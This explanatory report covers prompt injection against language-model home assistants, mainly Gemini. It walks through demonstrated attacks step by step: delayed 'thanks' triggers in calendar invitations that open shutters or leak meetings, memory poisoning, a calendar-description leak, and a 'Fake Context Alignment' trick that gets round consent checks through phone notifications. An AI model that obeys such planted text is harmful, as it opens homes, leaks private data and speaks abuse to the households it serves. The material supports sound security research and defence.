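# Prompt injection and unintended output in smart-home assistants connected to third-party services

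## How a home assistant is connected and what can go wrong

A home assistant is a voice assistant, used through a speaker, display or phone, that can read a user's accounts and operate household devices. Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant and Apple's Siri began by handling short commands, such as setting a timer or switching off a lamp. Since 2025 their makers have been rebuilding them on large language models, the type of AI program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The rebuilt assistants handle loosely worded requests, search calendars and messages for answers, and book rides or restaurants through outside companies.

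A connected home assistant can go wrong in two ways. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a message, an invitation or a sound that reaches the assistant. A misfire is an output or action that nobody requested and no attacker caused. The two can look alike to the user. If the lights come on at midnight, the cause could be a malicious calendar entry, dialogue on the television or a misheard sentence, and each calls for a different remedy.

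### Two requests, step by step

Before a request, a smart speaker listens only for its wake word, the name or phrase that opens the request. A small program on the device compares the most recent sound with the wake word and scores how well they match. The maker chooses the score needed to wake the speaker. Lowering that threshold means people have to repeat themselves less often, but it also lets more similar sounds wake the speaker. Waking in response to a sound other than the wake word is called an accidental activation.

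Speech recognition then turns the audio into text, which goes to the orchestrator, the language model that receives a request, decides which tools to call and composes the reply. A tool is a function the orchestrator can call, such as reading a calendar, sending a message or unlocking a door. Software around the model combines the question with the maker's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, stored facts about the user and the conversation so far. Together these form the context, which is all the text the model works from at a given moment. The model uses this context to generate a call to the calendar tool with today's date. It cannot open the calendar itself, so ordinary software recognises the call, presents the user's credentials to the calendar service and fetches the entries.

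The service returns more text, such as "Dentist, 3 pm" and "Dinner with Priya, 7 pm". The software adds this to the context and runs the model again. This time the model generates a sentence for the user, and a speech synthesiser reads it out.

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes this kind of design in Google's Gemini assistants as of early 2025, with an extra layer of specialised agents between the orchestrator and the services. Google Calendar, Gmail and the Google Home devices each had a separate agent with its own tools. The orchestrator planned a series of tasks and gave each one to the agent with the right tool.

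Now the person adds, "Thanks. Turn off the living room lights." The orchestrator calls a device tool, software sends the command to the lamps, and the speaker confirms. If the next request is "turn them back on", the assistant can tell what "them" refers to only because the earlier exchange is still in the context. In November 2026, *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026) reported a fix for a bug that occasionally made Google's Gemini lose track of the conversation when someone asked for the lights back on.

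The conversation therefore has to stay in the context, which means the text from the calendar is still there when the model selects an action for the lights.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model takes in one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and generates what should come next. That sequence contains the maker's rules, the user's question and the titles of the day's appointments. Markers separate these parts, and developers train models to rank the maker's instructions above text that a tool has returned. That ranking is only a learned tendency, so a sentence in a calendar entry can still affect the next tool call in the way a sentence from the user does. Database programmers had a related problem when customers typed commands into a field meant for their names, and the standard fix was to send commands and data to the database separately. That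 fix isn't available for a language model, because its context has no separate channel for data.

Suppose the title of Priya's invitation contains a sentence telling the assistant to open a window. The user asks only about appointments. The calendar tool returns the title, as it should. The orchestrator then receives text that looks like an instruction, and may carry it out. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the assistant reads for its user, such as an invitation or a message. In direct prompt injection, the person talking or typing to the assistant supplies the malicious instructions. Nassi and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the user is the attacker (direct) or the victim (indirect).

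With a delayed trigger, the planted sentence stays in the context until the user says something ordinary, such as "thanks". The delay got around a precaution in Google's design. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, and each agent's working text stayed private, which should have kept a problem in the calendar from spreading to other agents. But the calendar agent's output still went to the orchestrator, where it could trigger a different agent on a later turn. The three researchers used this method to open a window with a calendar invitation.

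Older assistants were less exposed to prompt injection because they matched speech to fixed intents. An intent is a named type of request with blanks to fill, such as "set timer" with a duration or "read calendar" with a date. A classifier picked the intent and filled the blanks, and hand-written code did the rest. For a calendar request, the code put the entries into a template and the assistant read the result aloud. It would have read out an insulting event title, but no component treated titles as possible instructions.

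To get that safety, people had to phrase things the right way. Google says it is replacing Assistant because natural language spares users from memorising commands, according to Infobae's *Google Assistant desaparecerá de los altavoces de Google en 2027* (2026). In Android Authority's *I just got Gemini on my Google Home and Nest speakers*, a reviewer who got Gemini on four home devices found that it could handle a question Assistant never could, about when Real Madrid would next play and whether the calendar was free that day. But Assistant had answered each type of question in one predictable form, while Gemini's answers to similar questions varied in length and order, which the reviewer found tiresome. This variation also makes misfires harder to test for, because a tester can work through a finite list of intents and check the code behind each, whereas testing a language model gives a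 success rate only for the phrasings somebody thought to try.

An assistant that acted only on the user's own words would lose much of what people want from it. Engadget's *Apple HomeView hands-on* describes a demonstration of Apple's new home display in which one sample request was to play the song that a friend named Jeff had texted about. Jeff's text is supposed to determine what the speaker plays. A defence has to allow that and still stop a text from unlocking the door.

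### Accounts, skills, memory and whoever is in the room

The calendar tool works because the user once linked an account. In account linking, the user signs in with the outside company and approves a list of permissions. The company, now a connected service, issues the assistant a token, a digital pass that the assistant presents with each later call. The token usually lasts until somebody revokes it, and it covers every approved permission, including any the user didn't need.

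Outside companies can also supply a skill, a third-party voice app that runs inside an assistant. The user opens a traditional skill by name, and it takes over the conversation for a while. The developer's server receives the request and returns words for the speaker to say. A newer route is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which a service describes its functions to an AI model so that the model can call them. Wilmot reported in *Alexa+ just got a major free update* that Amazon is adopting MCP for Alexa+. The descriptions are ordinary prose and go into the model's context, so a service can put text there before the user has ever called one of its functions.

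Nassi and colleagues distinguish Gemini's short-term memory, which holds the content of the current session, from its long-term memory, which holds facts the user has saved and information from files, emails and meetings. Memory poisoning means planting a false fact or an instruction in what the assistant stores between conversations. It is harder to undo than planting content in the current session, because deleting the original message does not delete what the assistant stored from it.

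The range of people who contribute text to home assistants keeps growing. Bee, an Amazon wearable, turns the wearer's conversations into summaries and to-do lists. Amazon (2026) announced in October that users could connect it to Alexa+ and ask for those summaries aloud. Anyone who talks with the wearer then supplies some of the words that Alexa+ may later read.

A phone normally belongs to one person, but an Amazon executive interviewed in Modern Retail's *Amazon says customers make three times more purchases on Alexa+* described Alexa as "built for the whole household, not just one person". A household profile links a voice or a face to a person, so that "my calendar" brings up the right one, and a child profile limits what the assistant will play, answer or buy. Recognition can fail, and many functions do not depend on it. Lights and music generally respond to any voice in the room, including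 a guest's or a television actor's. A stranger who tells the speaker to switch off the heating is using the assistant without permission, but this becomes direct prompt injection only when the stranger tries to get the model to ignore a restriction.

One common safeguard requires the assistant to ask the user for confirmation before it carries out a sensitive action. On a shared speaker, however, the "yes" may come from anyone.

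Apple has gone furthest in tying private data to individual users. Its HomeView display recognises up to six people and separates shared functions, such as lights and music, from private ones, such as messages and calendars. A user can access the private functions only if their iPhone is at home, on the same Wi-Fi network and recently unlocked, according to Tom's Guide's *I saw Apple's HomeView early*. This protects well against a nosy guest but does little against indirect prompt injection, in which an authorised user asks the assistant about a message that an attacker wrote.

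### The products in late 2026

Alexa+ is the most widely available of the rebuilt assistants. It runs on models from Amazon and the AI company Anthropic, and from February 2026 American Prime subscribers could use it at no extra cost, according to MacRumors' *Amazon's Alexa+ Now Free for All U.S. Prime Members* (2026). It can order takeaway food, reserve tables, book rides and repairs, and work with Ring security cameras. Wilmot noted that by July it also worked with device brands including Bosch and the lock maker Yale Home, and with services including Uber, OpenTable and Ticketmaster. The Echo Dot speaker released in October has a built-in hub for lights, locks and thermostats. When Alexa+ reached Japan that month, Amazon's presenters had it look up free weekends and start a restaurant booking, according to a Japanese news report, *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026). They also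 said that Alexa had carried out more than 2.6 billion smart-home actions in Japan over the past year. Nearly all of these must have been on the older version.

The number of people who use Alexa+ on a speaker is harder to determine. Amazon (2026) put the number of customers using "the new Alexa experiences" in the hundreds of millions, but that phrase is broad. In May 2026 the company gave the Alexa name to the shopping chatbot on its website and app, previously called Rufus, which alone had more than 400 million users in twelve months, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon says more than 400M customers have used Alexa for Shopping* (2026). Many of the hundreds of millions may have been typing questions about products into this chatbot. In March, a month after the American launch, the Amazon executive said that tens of millions of Prime members were using Alexa+, which is probably the safer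 minimum estimate.

Gemini for Home, which Google announced in August 2025, was still in Early Access in late November 2026. It operates lights, thermostats, locks and media players, sets reminders, and answers questions using the calendar and the web. There seems to be no public count of its users. According to Engadget's *Google is finally retiring the Nest app early next year* (2026), Google will replace Assistant with Gemini on speakers and displays on 2 August 2027, so the number of users will rise whether or not people choose to switch. The attacks by Nassi and colleagues predate Gemini for Home. They worked on the Gemini web and phone apps and on Google Assistant, so they are evidence about closely related products rather than Gemini for Home itself.

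Apple released its rebuilt Siri, called Siri AI, on 14 September 2026. It was a beta that users had to switch on, some after a waiting list, and the full version needs an iPhone 15 Pro or later, according to IBTimes Australia's *Apple Releases iOS 27 With Long-Awaited Siri AI Overhaul*. Siri AI can search emails, texts, files, photos and notes, and can send replies and move meetings in apps that support it. MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* includes a sample request for the door code that a friend sent by text. HomeView, on sale since 13 November, offers these features on a kitchen counter and also locks doors, adjusts the thermostat and shows security cameras, according to Digital Trends' *Apple just gave your home a brain, and it’s called HomeView*.

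Siri AI's reach in homes is still small. IBTimes UK's *Apple Launches Two New Products on Friday* (2026) reported that Apple launched HomeView in eight countries but not in the European Union, where Siri AI is unavailable on iPhones. Apple's newest small speaker, the HomePod mini 2, still lacked Siri AI in mid-November. MacRumors' *Siri AI Still Not Enabled on HomePod Mini 2* (2026) points to the speaker's 2 gigabytes of memory, against the 8 that Siri AI requires. Apple promises to add the feature in a later update, with a paired iPhone or iPad processing personal requests, but for now what Siri can read depends heavily on which Apple device receives the question.

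Home Assistant, capitalized, is the name of free, open-source software that a household runs on its own small computer to control devices from many manufacturers. Its voice control can work with fixed sentences, which is the older method, or the owner can connect a language model and choose which devices it may operate. The project is making the second option easier. Franck Nijhof, who writes its release notes, listed a one-click way to connect an AI in October (Nijhof (2026), in *2026.10*) and an AI assistant that helps set up the home in December (Nijhof (2026), in *2026.12*). In the December notes, he also asks readers whether their television has ever turned on the lights because something on it sounded like "Okay Nabu", one of the wake words. SmartDomotica's *Home Assistant 2026.12* explains that, in the remedy now on trial, a larger model on the household's own server checks the wake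 word a second time.

Software that runs at home can still include code from third parties. Since November, Home Assistant's built-in marketplace has offered community extensions that its team neither reviews nor supports, according to the German report *Home Assistant 2026.11*. The *2025 Annual Report* of the Open Home Foundation, the non-profit behind the project, gives more than 2.28 million active households. This is consistent with a separate count from August 2026, when some 661,000 installations were sharing usage data. Home Assistant estimates that under a quarter of users do so, which implies at least 2.6 million installations. Both figures cover the whole platform, and it remains unknown what share of those homes talk to it and what smaller share do so through a language model.

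### Four kinds of harm

Incidents differ in whether an attacker is involved and whether the harm comes through the assistant's words or its actions.

| | Harm through what the assistant says | Harm through what the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| **An attacker caused it** | A planted invitation makes the speaker recite abuse. | A planted invitation makes the assistant open a window. |
| **No attacker caused it** | The speaker reads one resident's appointments to a guest. | Television dialogue wakes the speaker and the lights come on. |

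The table's categories overlap slightly. A door code read aloud to the wrong person is speech, but it lets that person open the door. The household hears the same thing whether a television produces the wake word by accident or an advertiser puts it in a commercial on purpose, but only the advertiser's case belongs in the upper row. The table is still useful for sorting remedies. A filter that looks for planted instructions can't prevent the problems in the lower row, and a lock that ignores voice commands removes one danger from both rows of the right-hand column.

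### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Most of what researchers know about the upper row comes from attack demonstrations. A successful demonstration proves that a given attack worked against a given product on a given date. It cannot show how often criminals use the method, and the maker may have fixed the vulnerability since. For example, Nassi and colleagues attacked only their own accounts, and Google added defences before they published. A failed attack proves even less, because a different wording might have worked.

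In sound experiments, researchers play speech, television or altered audio to smart speakers and measure how often they wake or carry out commands. The results may not hold for other rooms, distances or devices. Audits of skill stores count how many third-party apps break the rules or ask for more data than they need, and can show that a store's checks let bad apps through. They rarely show whether anyone installed those apps and was harmed.

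Reports from homes show that something happened to an actual household, often something no laboratory had thought to test. But people write about the startling cases, seldom have the logs to identify a cause, and never report the thousands of requests that went well. Amazon counts 2.6 billion actions a year in Japan, so an error rate of one in a million would still produce 2,600 incidents a year there. Even a very reliable product can therefore generate a steady number of alarming reports.

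Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, allow fair comparisons between models and between defences because every system faces the same attacks. However, a real attacker who knows the defence can adapt to it, and the simulated home in a benchmark may lack the tools and confirmation steps of a product on sale. Risk estimates score how likely each attack is and how much damage it would do, which helps in deciding which danger to deal with first. But the likelihood scores mostly reflect how easy an attack would be, and nobody has measured how many people want to try one.

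## Attacks demonstrated through calendar invitations and email

By February 2025, Nassi, Cohen and Yair had got Google's Gemini assistants to open windows, start a video call and leak private data, mostly by putting a few sentences of plain English in the title of a calendar invitation. They presented the work that August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. They wanted to show that an assistant built on a language model is much easier to attack than earlier AI systems. Many security professionals used to regard attacks on AI as impractical, a view the three trace on their project page to a decade of academic work on image classifiers. In that work, researchers altered a picture too slightly for anyone to notice so that a program would mislabel it, which usually took inside access to the model, expensive computers and expertise in machine learning.

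### What an attacker needs

Nassi and colleagues assume an attacker who has an ordinary laptop, the victim's email address, about the computing skills of a bachelor's graduate, and less than a day to prepare. However, Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) reports that they said pretty much anyone could write such a prompt. But in the same article, Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher whose earlier work they built on, said the attacks might take a hacker some effort.

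The victim also has to ask Gemini about upcoming events or recent emails. Because people check these several times a day, the researchers call the method a "1/2-click" attack, halfway between one that needs a mistake from the victim and one that needs no action. To attack more people, the attacker only has to send the invitation to more addresses.

An attacker may need a little more than an email address to attack a home. The invitation that switched on the boiler referred to it as "boiler", so it could work only where Gemini controlled a device with that name. A stranger would have to guess which devices the household owns and what it calls them, but a former flatmate would know. The researchers list burglars, marketers and detectives as likely attackers, along with a spouse or boss who wants to know where someone is. Attackers with the most personal motives tend to know the most about the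 household.

All the attacks on household devices went through the Gemini phone app, although the researchers also tested the web app and the version of Google Assistant that runs on Gemini. A victim could therefore trigger an attack while away, even when nobody is home to notice.

### From invitation to open window

The researchers staged the household attacks in a new flat in Tel Aviv. According to Wired, the flat had internet-connected lights, a boiler that could be switched on remotely, and motorised shutters over four windows in the living room and kitchen.

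The attacker creates a calendar event with the instruction in its title and invites the resident. Google Calendar adds the event to the resident's calendar, where it has no effect until the resident asks Gemini what is on this week. The orchestrator then starts the calendar agent, which fetches the events and returns their titles, including the planted one. Every component has worked correctly up to this point, because the resident asked for the week's events.

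The researchers worded the event's title so that the calendar data seemed to end partway through and new instructions seemed to begin. These instructions told Gemini to operate the home, but only after the user said "thanks" or one of a few other polite words. Gemini lists the week's events as usual, and the title's text is now in the orchestrator's context.

The resident says "thanks". A person would take that as the end of the conversation, but it also meets the condition in the title. The orchestrator then calls the Google Home agent with a command to open the window. Google Home opens it because the command comes from the resident's own assistant and carries the resident's permissions.

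Nassi and colleagues describe opening windows, and warn that a burglar could climb in or that somebody outside could photograph the residents. Wired, however, reports that the shutters rolled up in the flat. Raised shutters expose a room to view, but a burglar would still have to get past the glass if the window behind them was shut. The same command would be more dangerous in a home with motorised windows.

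Gemini's calendar display puts some events behind a "Show more" button, and events that the user never expanded still entered the context, according to Information Security Buzz. A resident could therefore trigger an instruction hidden in an event's title without ever seeing it on the screen.

### Why separate contexts did not stop it

Separating the agents limited what the calendar agent could do by itself. If it treated the planted title as an instruction, it could delete an appointment, but it had no tool to control the window and could not start the Google Home agent.

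The calendar agent's answer to the orchestrator had to include the event titles because the user had asked for them. The separation between agents held throughout the attack but did not stop it, because the attacker's text took the same route as every legitimate answer.

Nassi and colleagues nevertheless recommend context isolation, which they define in almost the same terms as the safeguard they had just bypassed. They also propose that once a tool has brought in outside material, the assistant should not start other agents unless the user confirms. This fits the problem better, but a strict version would also interrupt a request to play the song that a friend texted about.

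### Where the delayed trigger came from

The wait for "thanks" got around a separate precaution that Rehberger had already bypassed. In November 2023, while testing Gemini, then called Bard, he noticed that Google blocked some tools after the model had read untrusted material. Gemini would still search for flights, hotels or YouTube videos, but it would not call the tool that opened the user's emails and documents.

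But this restriction lasted for only one turn of the conversation (one message from the user and the reply to it). Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* describes how Rehberger wrote an email containing an instruction that would take effect at the user's next request. Gemini retrieved the email and did nothing suspicious. When the user asked something else, it searched the user's files for a document about cats and displayed the contents.

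The safeguard in effect checked whether untrusted material had arrived during the current turn. On the next turn, the only new text was the user's own message, so the restriction no longer applied, even though the email was still in the context. Rehberger calls this a case of the confused deputy, a computer security term for a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

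At that stage, the tool could bring a private document into the chat, but Google had closed the known route for sending its contents to an attacker. Rehberger warned that the danger would be high if Google added tools that could change things as well as read them. A year later, Nassi and colleagues used the same kind of delay to switch on a boiler.

Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes how Rehberger poisoned Gemini's long-term memory. The user uploaded a document about Albert Einstein and asked for a summary. The summary ended with an offer to say more about Einstein, and when the user accepted, Gemini saved several false facts about the user, including an age of 102. Gemini later gave that age when asked how old the user was. The user could have spotted the change, because Gemini displayed a notice with a link whenever it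 saved something. Google judged both the likelihood and the impact of the attack to be low.

### The fourteen scenarios

Nassi and colleagues sort their scenarios into five threat classes. In short-term context poisoning, planted text affects only the current conversation. Attacks in the other four classes also start this way. Rehberger's attack with the Einstein document is an example of long-term memory poisoning. Tool misuse turns an agent's own tools against the user, as when the calendar agent fetches the planted title and then deletes an event. Automatic agent invocation activates a different agent, as in the window case. Automatic app invocation opens other apps on the phone.

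| Scenario | Threat class | Assistant | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive speech | Short-term context poisoning | Google Assistant | Demonstrated |
| Spam | Short-term context poisoning | Phone app or Google Assistant (the paper gives both) | Demonstrated |
| Phishing | Short-term context poisoning | Google Assistant | Argued from the spam case |
| Disinformation | Long-term memory poisoning | Web app | Rehberger's earlier demonstration |
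| Deleting or adding events | Tool misuse | Web app | Demonstrated |
| Opening the windows | Automatic agent invocation | Phone app | Demonstrated |
| Switching on the boiler | Automatic agent invocation | Phone app | Demonstrated |
| Switching the lights | Automatic agent invocation | Phone app | Demonstrated |
| Downloading a file | Automatic app invocation | Phone app | Demonstrated |
| Locating the user | Automatic app invocation | Google Assistant | Demonstrated |
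| Streaming video of the user | Automatic app invocation | Phone app and Google Assistant | Demonstrated |
| Leaking meetings | Automatic app invocation | Phone app | Demonstrated |
| Leaking emails | Automatic app invocation | Phone app | Demonstrated |
| Self-spreading worm | Automatic app invocation | Phone app | Argued from the email case |

The researchers describe their own demonstrations of only 11 of the 14 scenarios. They argue that phishing and the worm are extensions of these, and they rely on Rehberger for disinformation. Nassi and colleagues advertised 15 exploits in the abstract for a talk at the CODE BLUE 2025 conference.

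The attack that produced abusive speech needed the least access. When the victim asked Google Assistant about upcoming meetings, it said that medical test results showed a disease, then insulted the victim and urged suicide. A child might hear such a message on a kitchen speaker. The attack used no tool beyond the calendar lookup the victim had requested, so requiring confirmation before sensitive actions would not have prevented it. Almost any English word could trigger it, not just "thanks".

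The spam attack worked in a similar way. After the user thanked the assistant, it recommended investing in a project on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and supplied a link. In the phishing scenario, an attacker could just as easily link to a fake login page. The researchers argue that people would trust such a link more from Google's assistant than from a text message. That seems plausible, but they did not test it.

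In the web app, a planted title caused Gemini to delete a random upcoming event, and the researchers also used the method to add events. Losing an appointment is less serious than having a window opened, but better separation between agents would not have prevented this attack, because it stayed entirely within the calendar agent.

The boiler and lights attacks followed the same steps as the window attack. Leaving the boiler on costs more than leaving the lights on, and a resident who is away might not find out for days. Nassi and colleagues write that they turned the lights on, but their project page lists turning them off, and Wired reports that the lights went out. The paper's text for the lights attack is a copy of the text for the window attack, apparently by mistake. The researchers' recordings of their demonstrations, which they shared with Google, are better evidence.

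The remaining attacks used an agent that could open links and apps on the phone, and they worked only on Android. One opened a web page that the researchers controlled. The page received the phone's IP address, which is enough to estimate the user's neighbourhood or town, and could also start downloading a file. The file would usually have to be opened before it could infect the phone.

Another attack opened a Zoom link and streamed video of the user into the attacker's meeting. In one version, according to Wired, Gemini asked whether it could do anything else, and the call began when the user said "no". The researchers also launched the Zoom attack from the subject line of an email.

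The researchers used two invitations to leak the calendar. The first led Gemini to write a web address that included the titles of the day's events, and the second led it to open that address when the user said "thanks". Opening an address sends it to the website's server, so the titles of six meetings ended up in a log that the attacker could read. A similar attack on the inbox took a single email. The address in that demonstration contained the subject line of one email and none of the message itself, although the researchers describe the attack as exfiltrating emails. A subject line can still reveal a hospital appointment or a login code.

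The worm would combine these pieces. It would collect contacts from the victim's emails and send each contact a message containing the same instruction, so each new victim would expose their own contacts. This would be the most serious scenario because the worm could spread without further work by the attacker, but it is also among the scenarios with the least direct evidence.

### Whose invitations reach the calendar

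An invitation can affect a calendar query only if Google Calendar has added the event. Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* lists three settings that control whether this happens automatically. "From everyone" adds every invitation sent directly to the user. "Only if the sender is known" adds invitations from people in the user's contacts or organisation and people the user has interacted with before, and leaves the others as emails. "When I respond to the invitation in email" adds nothing until the user replies. Google introduced the known-sender option in July 2022 to keep spam off calendars (Google, *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar*, 2022).

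Google and the researchers disagree about how much these settings would have protected an ordinary user. Andy Wen, a senior director of security product management at Google, told Wired that the researchers had changed the default setting for who could add invitations. The researchers replied that they had demonstrated some of the attacks with email subjects or document titles instead of invitations. That reply does not cover the attacks on the window, boiler and lights, which the paper describes as starting from an invitation.

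Sources also disagree about the default. Grossi (2026), in *Google Calendaring with Outside Collaborators*, writes that "From everyone" was the default at Brown University until March 2026, when the university switched to known senders after a rise in phishing through calendars. NC State announced the same switch in *Changes to Default Calendar Invite Setting*. "From everyone" was still the default for organisations in August 2026, according to a summary of a Google notice in The Note's *New admin controls for adding invitations to Google Calendar*. But Calendly, a scheduling company, describes the known-sender limit as the default in its help page *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, updated that September. Personal and workplace accounts may have different defaults. Most households would have personal accounts, for which Wen's statement and Calendly's page both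 suggest the stricter default.

Even the stricter setting does little against someone the victim knows. A former partner, colleague or landlord is probably already in the victim's contacts or has exchanged an email with them. Such people are also the most likely to know what devices are in the home. A stranger can also become a known sender, which NC State says happens once the user accepts an invitation from them or replies to an email.

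The calendar settings also have smaller gaps. Changing them affects only new invitations, so an event planted earlier stays on the calendar. An invitation kept off the calendar still arrives by email, and Gemini may process it when the user asks about the inbox. Nassi and colleagues add that Google warns users that the known-sender option may reveal to people that they are not in the user's contacts, which they think deters some users from choosing it.

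### How strong the demonstrations are

The study's main strength is that the researchers attacked products on sale. They had no special access to the model, and the commands went through Google's normal services to devices in a real flat. A simulation could not have shown that these parts worked together.

But the researchers played the victims themselves, so they knew what the devices were called, which question would bring up the planted event, and to say "thanks" afterwards. They did not recruit people who were unaware of the attack, so there is no evidence about how many would have noticed the event's title or ended the conversation without saying "thanks".

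The paper also reports no success rates. It does not give the number of attempts behind each video or how many wordings failed before one worked. A language model can respond differently to the same text each time, so a method that worked nine times in ten and one that worked once in fifty could produce identical videos. The paper's risk scores rate nearly all the attacks "very likely" but do not show how often each attack worked.

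A low success rate may not matter much to an attacker who can send thousands of invitations, but it matters more to one with a single target, because every failed attempt leaves a strange entry in the target's calendar.

### Disclosure and Google's reply

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025 through its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding vulnerabilities. Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes, met the researchers by video on 6 March, and sent them a statement for the paper on 26 June. The Black Hat talk took place more than five months after the initial report.

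In the statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks against its products. It did not dispute that they worked. It said it had given the problem high priority and had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers that look for planted instructions. Google's staff checked the fixes by rerunning the original attacks with many variations. The company also called the attack "novel". The combination of techniques was new, and the researchers believe it was the first attack on a generative AI system to have physical consequences. But Rehberger had reported the delayed trigger to Google in November 2023, about fifteen months before the researchers made their report.

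Wen told Wired that malicious hackers had not exploited the vulnerabilities and that real-world prompt injection was "exceedingly rare". Google is better placed than outsiders to know, since it can examine activity across its own services, but Wen gave no figures. An attack that only deleted an appointment or switched on a light might also go unreported.

### Private meetings copied into a new event

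Five months after the Black Hat talk, the security company Miggo showed that a calendar invitation could still make Gemini leak private information. SiliconANGLE reported the finding on 19 January 2026 in *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data*. Google confirmed the vulnerability and fixed it, according to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*.

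Miggo's researchers put their instruction in the event's description, whereas Nassi and colleagues had used the title. When the user asked an ordinary question about their schedule, Gemini summarised the user's meetings, including private ones, wrote the summary into the description of a new calendar event, and gave the user a harmless answer. The attacker could then read the summary in the new event. The attack depended on the user asking Gemini about their calendar, so SecurityWeek's description of it as happening without user interaction is true only in the sense that the user approved nothing.

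The attack was simpler than the earlier leak. It needed only one invitation, and the user did not have to say anything after the first question. The data left through the calendar rather than a web address, so Google's stricter handling of links did not stop it. Under Nassi and colleagues' classification, this is tool misuse, like their deletion of calendar events, and again no barrier between agents would have prevented it.

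The wording was also harder to detect, because Miggo made it resemble a request that a user might reasonably make, to summarise a week's meetings and create an event. A filter that searches for suspicious phrases has little to find in such text. The danger lay in where the text came from and where the summary would end up. In Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026), Liad Eliyahu, Miggo's head of research, locates the weakness in the integration itself. Gemini automatically processes event data to be helpful, so anyone who can influence that data can try to influence Gemini.

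The risk to a household depends on who can see the new event. SiliconANGLE reports that the attacker could see it in some companies' calendar set-ups, where colleagues can often see one another's entries. Personal calendars are usually less open, but TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites* describes a version in which Gemini adds the attacker to the new event, which would not depend on existing sharing. Many families also share a calendar, and a former partner who still has access to it could read the copied details.

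## Attacks demonstrated after the first fixes

On 17 August 2025, Or Yair, one of the three researchers behind the calendar attacks, reported a way around Google's new defences, less than eight weeks after Google had described them to the team. This time he put the hostile text in phone notifications instead of invitations. Yair leads a security research team at the company SafeBreach, according to Jungco (2026) in *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*. His account appeared on 3 June 2026 in SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair*.

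### Messages in place of invitations

On Android phones, Gemini can read out, summarise and answer notifications through a feature called Utilities. Notification text enters Gemini's context, just as event titles do, and Yair found that Gemini could treat it as instructions. He calls the attack surface "effectively infinite" because WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, Instagram, Messenger and ordinary text messages all produce notifications. The Hacker News points out that the attacker doesn't need to get a malicious app onto the phone.

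Users can set a calendar to reject invitations from strangers, but most phones accept texts from any number. In other respects, the notification attack exposed fewer people than the calendar attack. It worked only on Android, because Gemini cannot read notifications on iPhones or on the web. The digital rights group EFF found that Gemini had no access to notifications until the user granted it. Jungco's headline refers to millions of Android users, but there seems to be no public count of how many had granted this access. The victim also had to ask Gemini for new messages before dismissing the malicious one, whereas a planted event can stay on a calendar for weeks.

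### Which repairs held

Yair first tried to open a window using the delayed trigger from the calendar attacks. Gemini refused every time, so Google's fix worked against the attack it was built to stop.

Yair then looked for conditions under which Gemini would still open the window. It did so when the user asked outright, and when the planted text made Gemini ask aloud whether to open the window and the user said "yes". He inferred that a check compared the user's latest words with Gemini's latest reply, and allowed a sensitive action if the "yes" made sense as an answer. He could only observe Gemini from the outside, so Google's mechanism may differ.

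Google had also made Gemini refuse web addresses that its Safe Browsing database did not rate as safe and, as far as Yair could tell, any address with extra data attached. The leaks in the calendar study had relied on such extra data. Yair reports no such leaks, which suggests that this repair held too. The part that failed was the check on consent. Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack* (2026) concludes without qualification that the defences failed, which overstates these mixed results.

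### A "yes" to a different question

The check relied on the user's answer and Gemini's own reply. The user's answer was genuine, but Gemini wrote its reply from a context that included the attacker's text, so the attacker could influence what the user appeared to be answering.

Yair calls his method Fake Context Alignment. He got Gemini to ask for permission to open the window and, in the same reply, ask a harmless question, such as whether the user needed anything else. The user noticed only the harmless question and said "yes". The check used the whole reply, in which "yes" also answered the request for permission, so Google Home opened the window.

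The "thanks" in the earlier attack was not consent to anything, and a better check could detect that. In the new attack, the conversation history shows a question about the window followed by a "yes". A resident who complained afterwards would have trouble proving that they had not agreed, and an engineer reading the log might reasonably conclude that the assistant had worked as designed.

Confirmation protects a household only if the user understood the same question that the system recorded. Here the language model wrote the question, and software treated the model's text as an accurate record of what the user had heard. This particular gap should close if ordinary software presented the question instead, in fixed words and with nothing added before or after it.

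### Why voice makes it worse

A voice assistant's user hears a reply once and must rely on memory when answering, whereas a user in a typed chat can scroll up and reread the whole reply first.

Voice conversation also helps Yair's attack, which requires the user to take one more turn. After a question, Gemini opens the microphone and waits, so the user replies almost automatically, whereas someone typing might close the app.

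Yair reasons that people who ask Gemini to read out their notifications are probably doing something that keeps them from looking at the screen, such as driving, because anyone holding a phone would just glance at it. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* also identifies hands-free use as the main worry. Users of a smart speaker without a display would have no screen to check, although Yair attacked the assistant on a phone and did not test speakers.

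Yair expects users to dismiss anything odd in the reply as a glitch. That is plausible, since voice assistants often malfunction, but the study reports no trial with people unaware of the attack. It also gives no success rate. SafeBreach describes notification attacks as reliable without saying how many attempts each video took.

### What the attack could do

Some of the effects needed no consent, because the attacker only had to change what Gemini said. In one demonstration, Gemini announced a fake WhatsApp message in which a named colleague asked for research documents to be uploaded to a shared folder. In another version, the attacker did not know any of the victim's contacts, but Gemini had already loaded the waiting notifications and could attribute the fake message to someone who had sent one of them. An attacker could therefore send the same text to many people without researching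 any of them.

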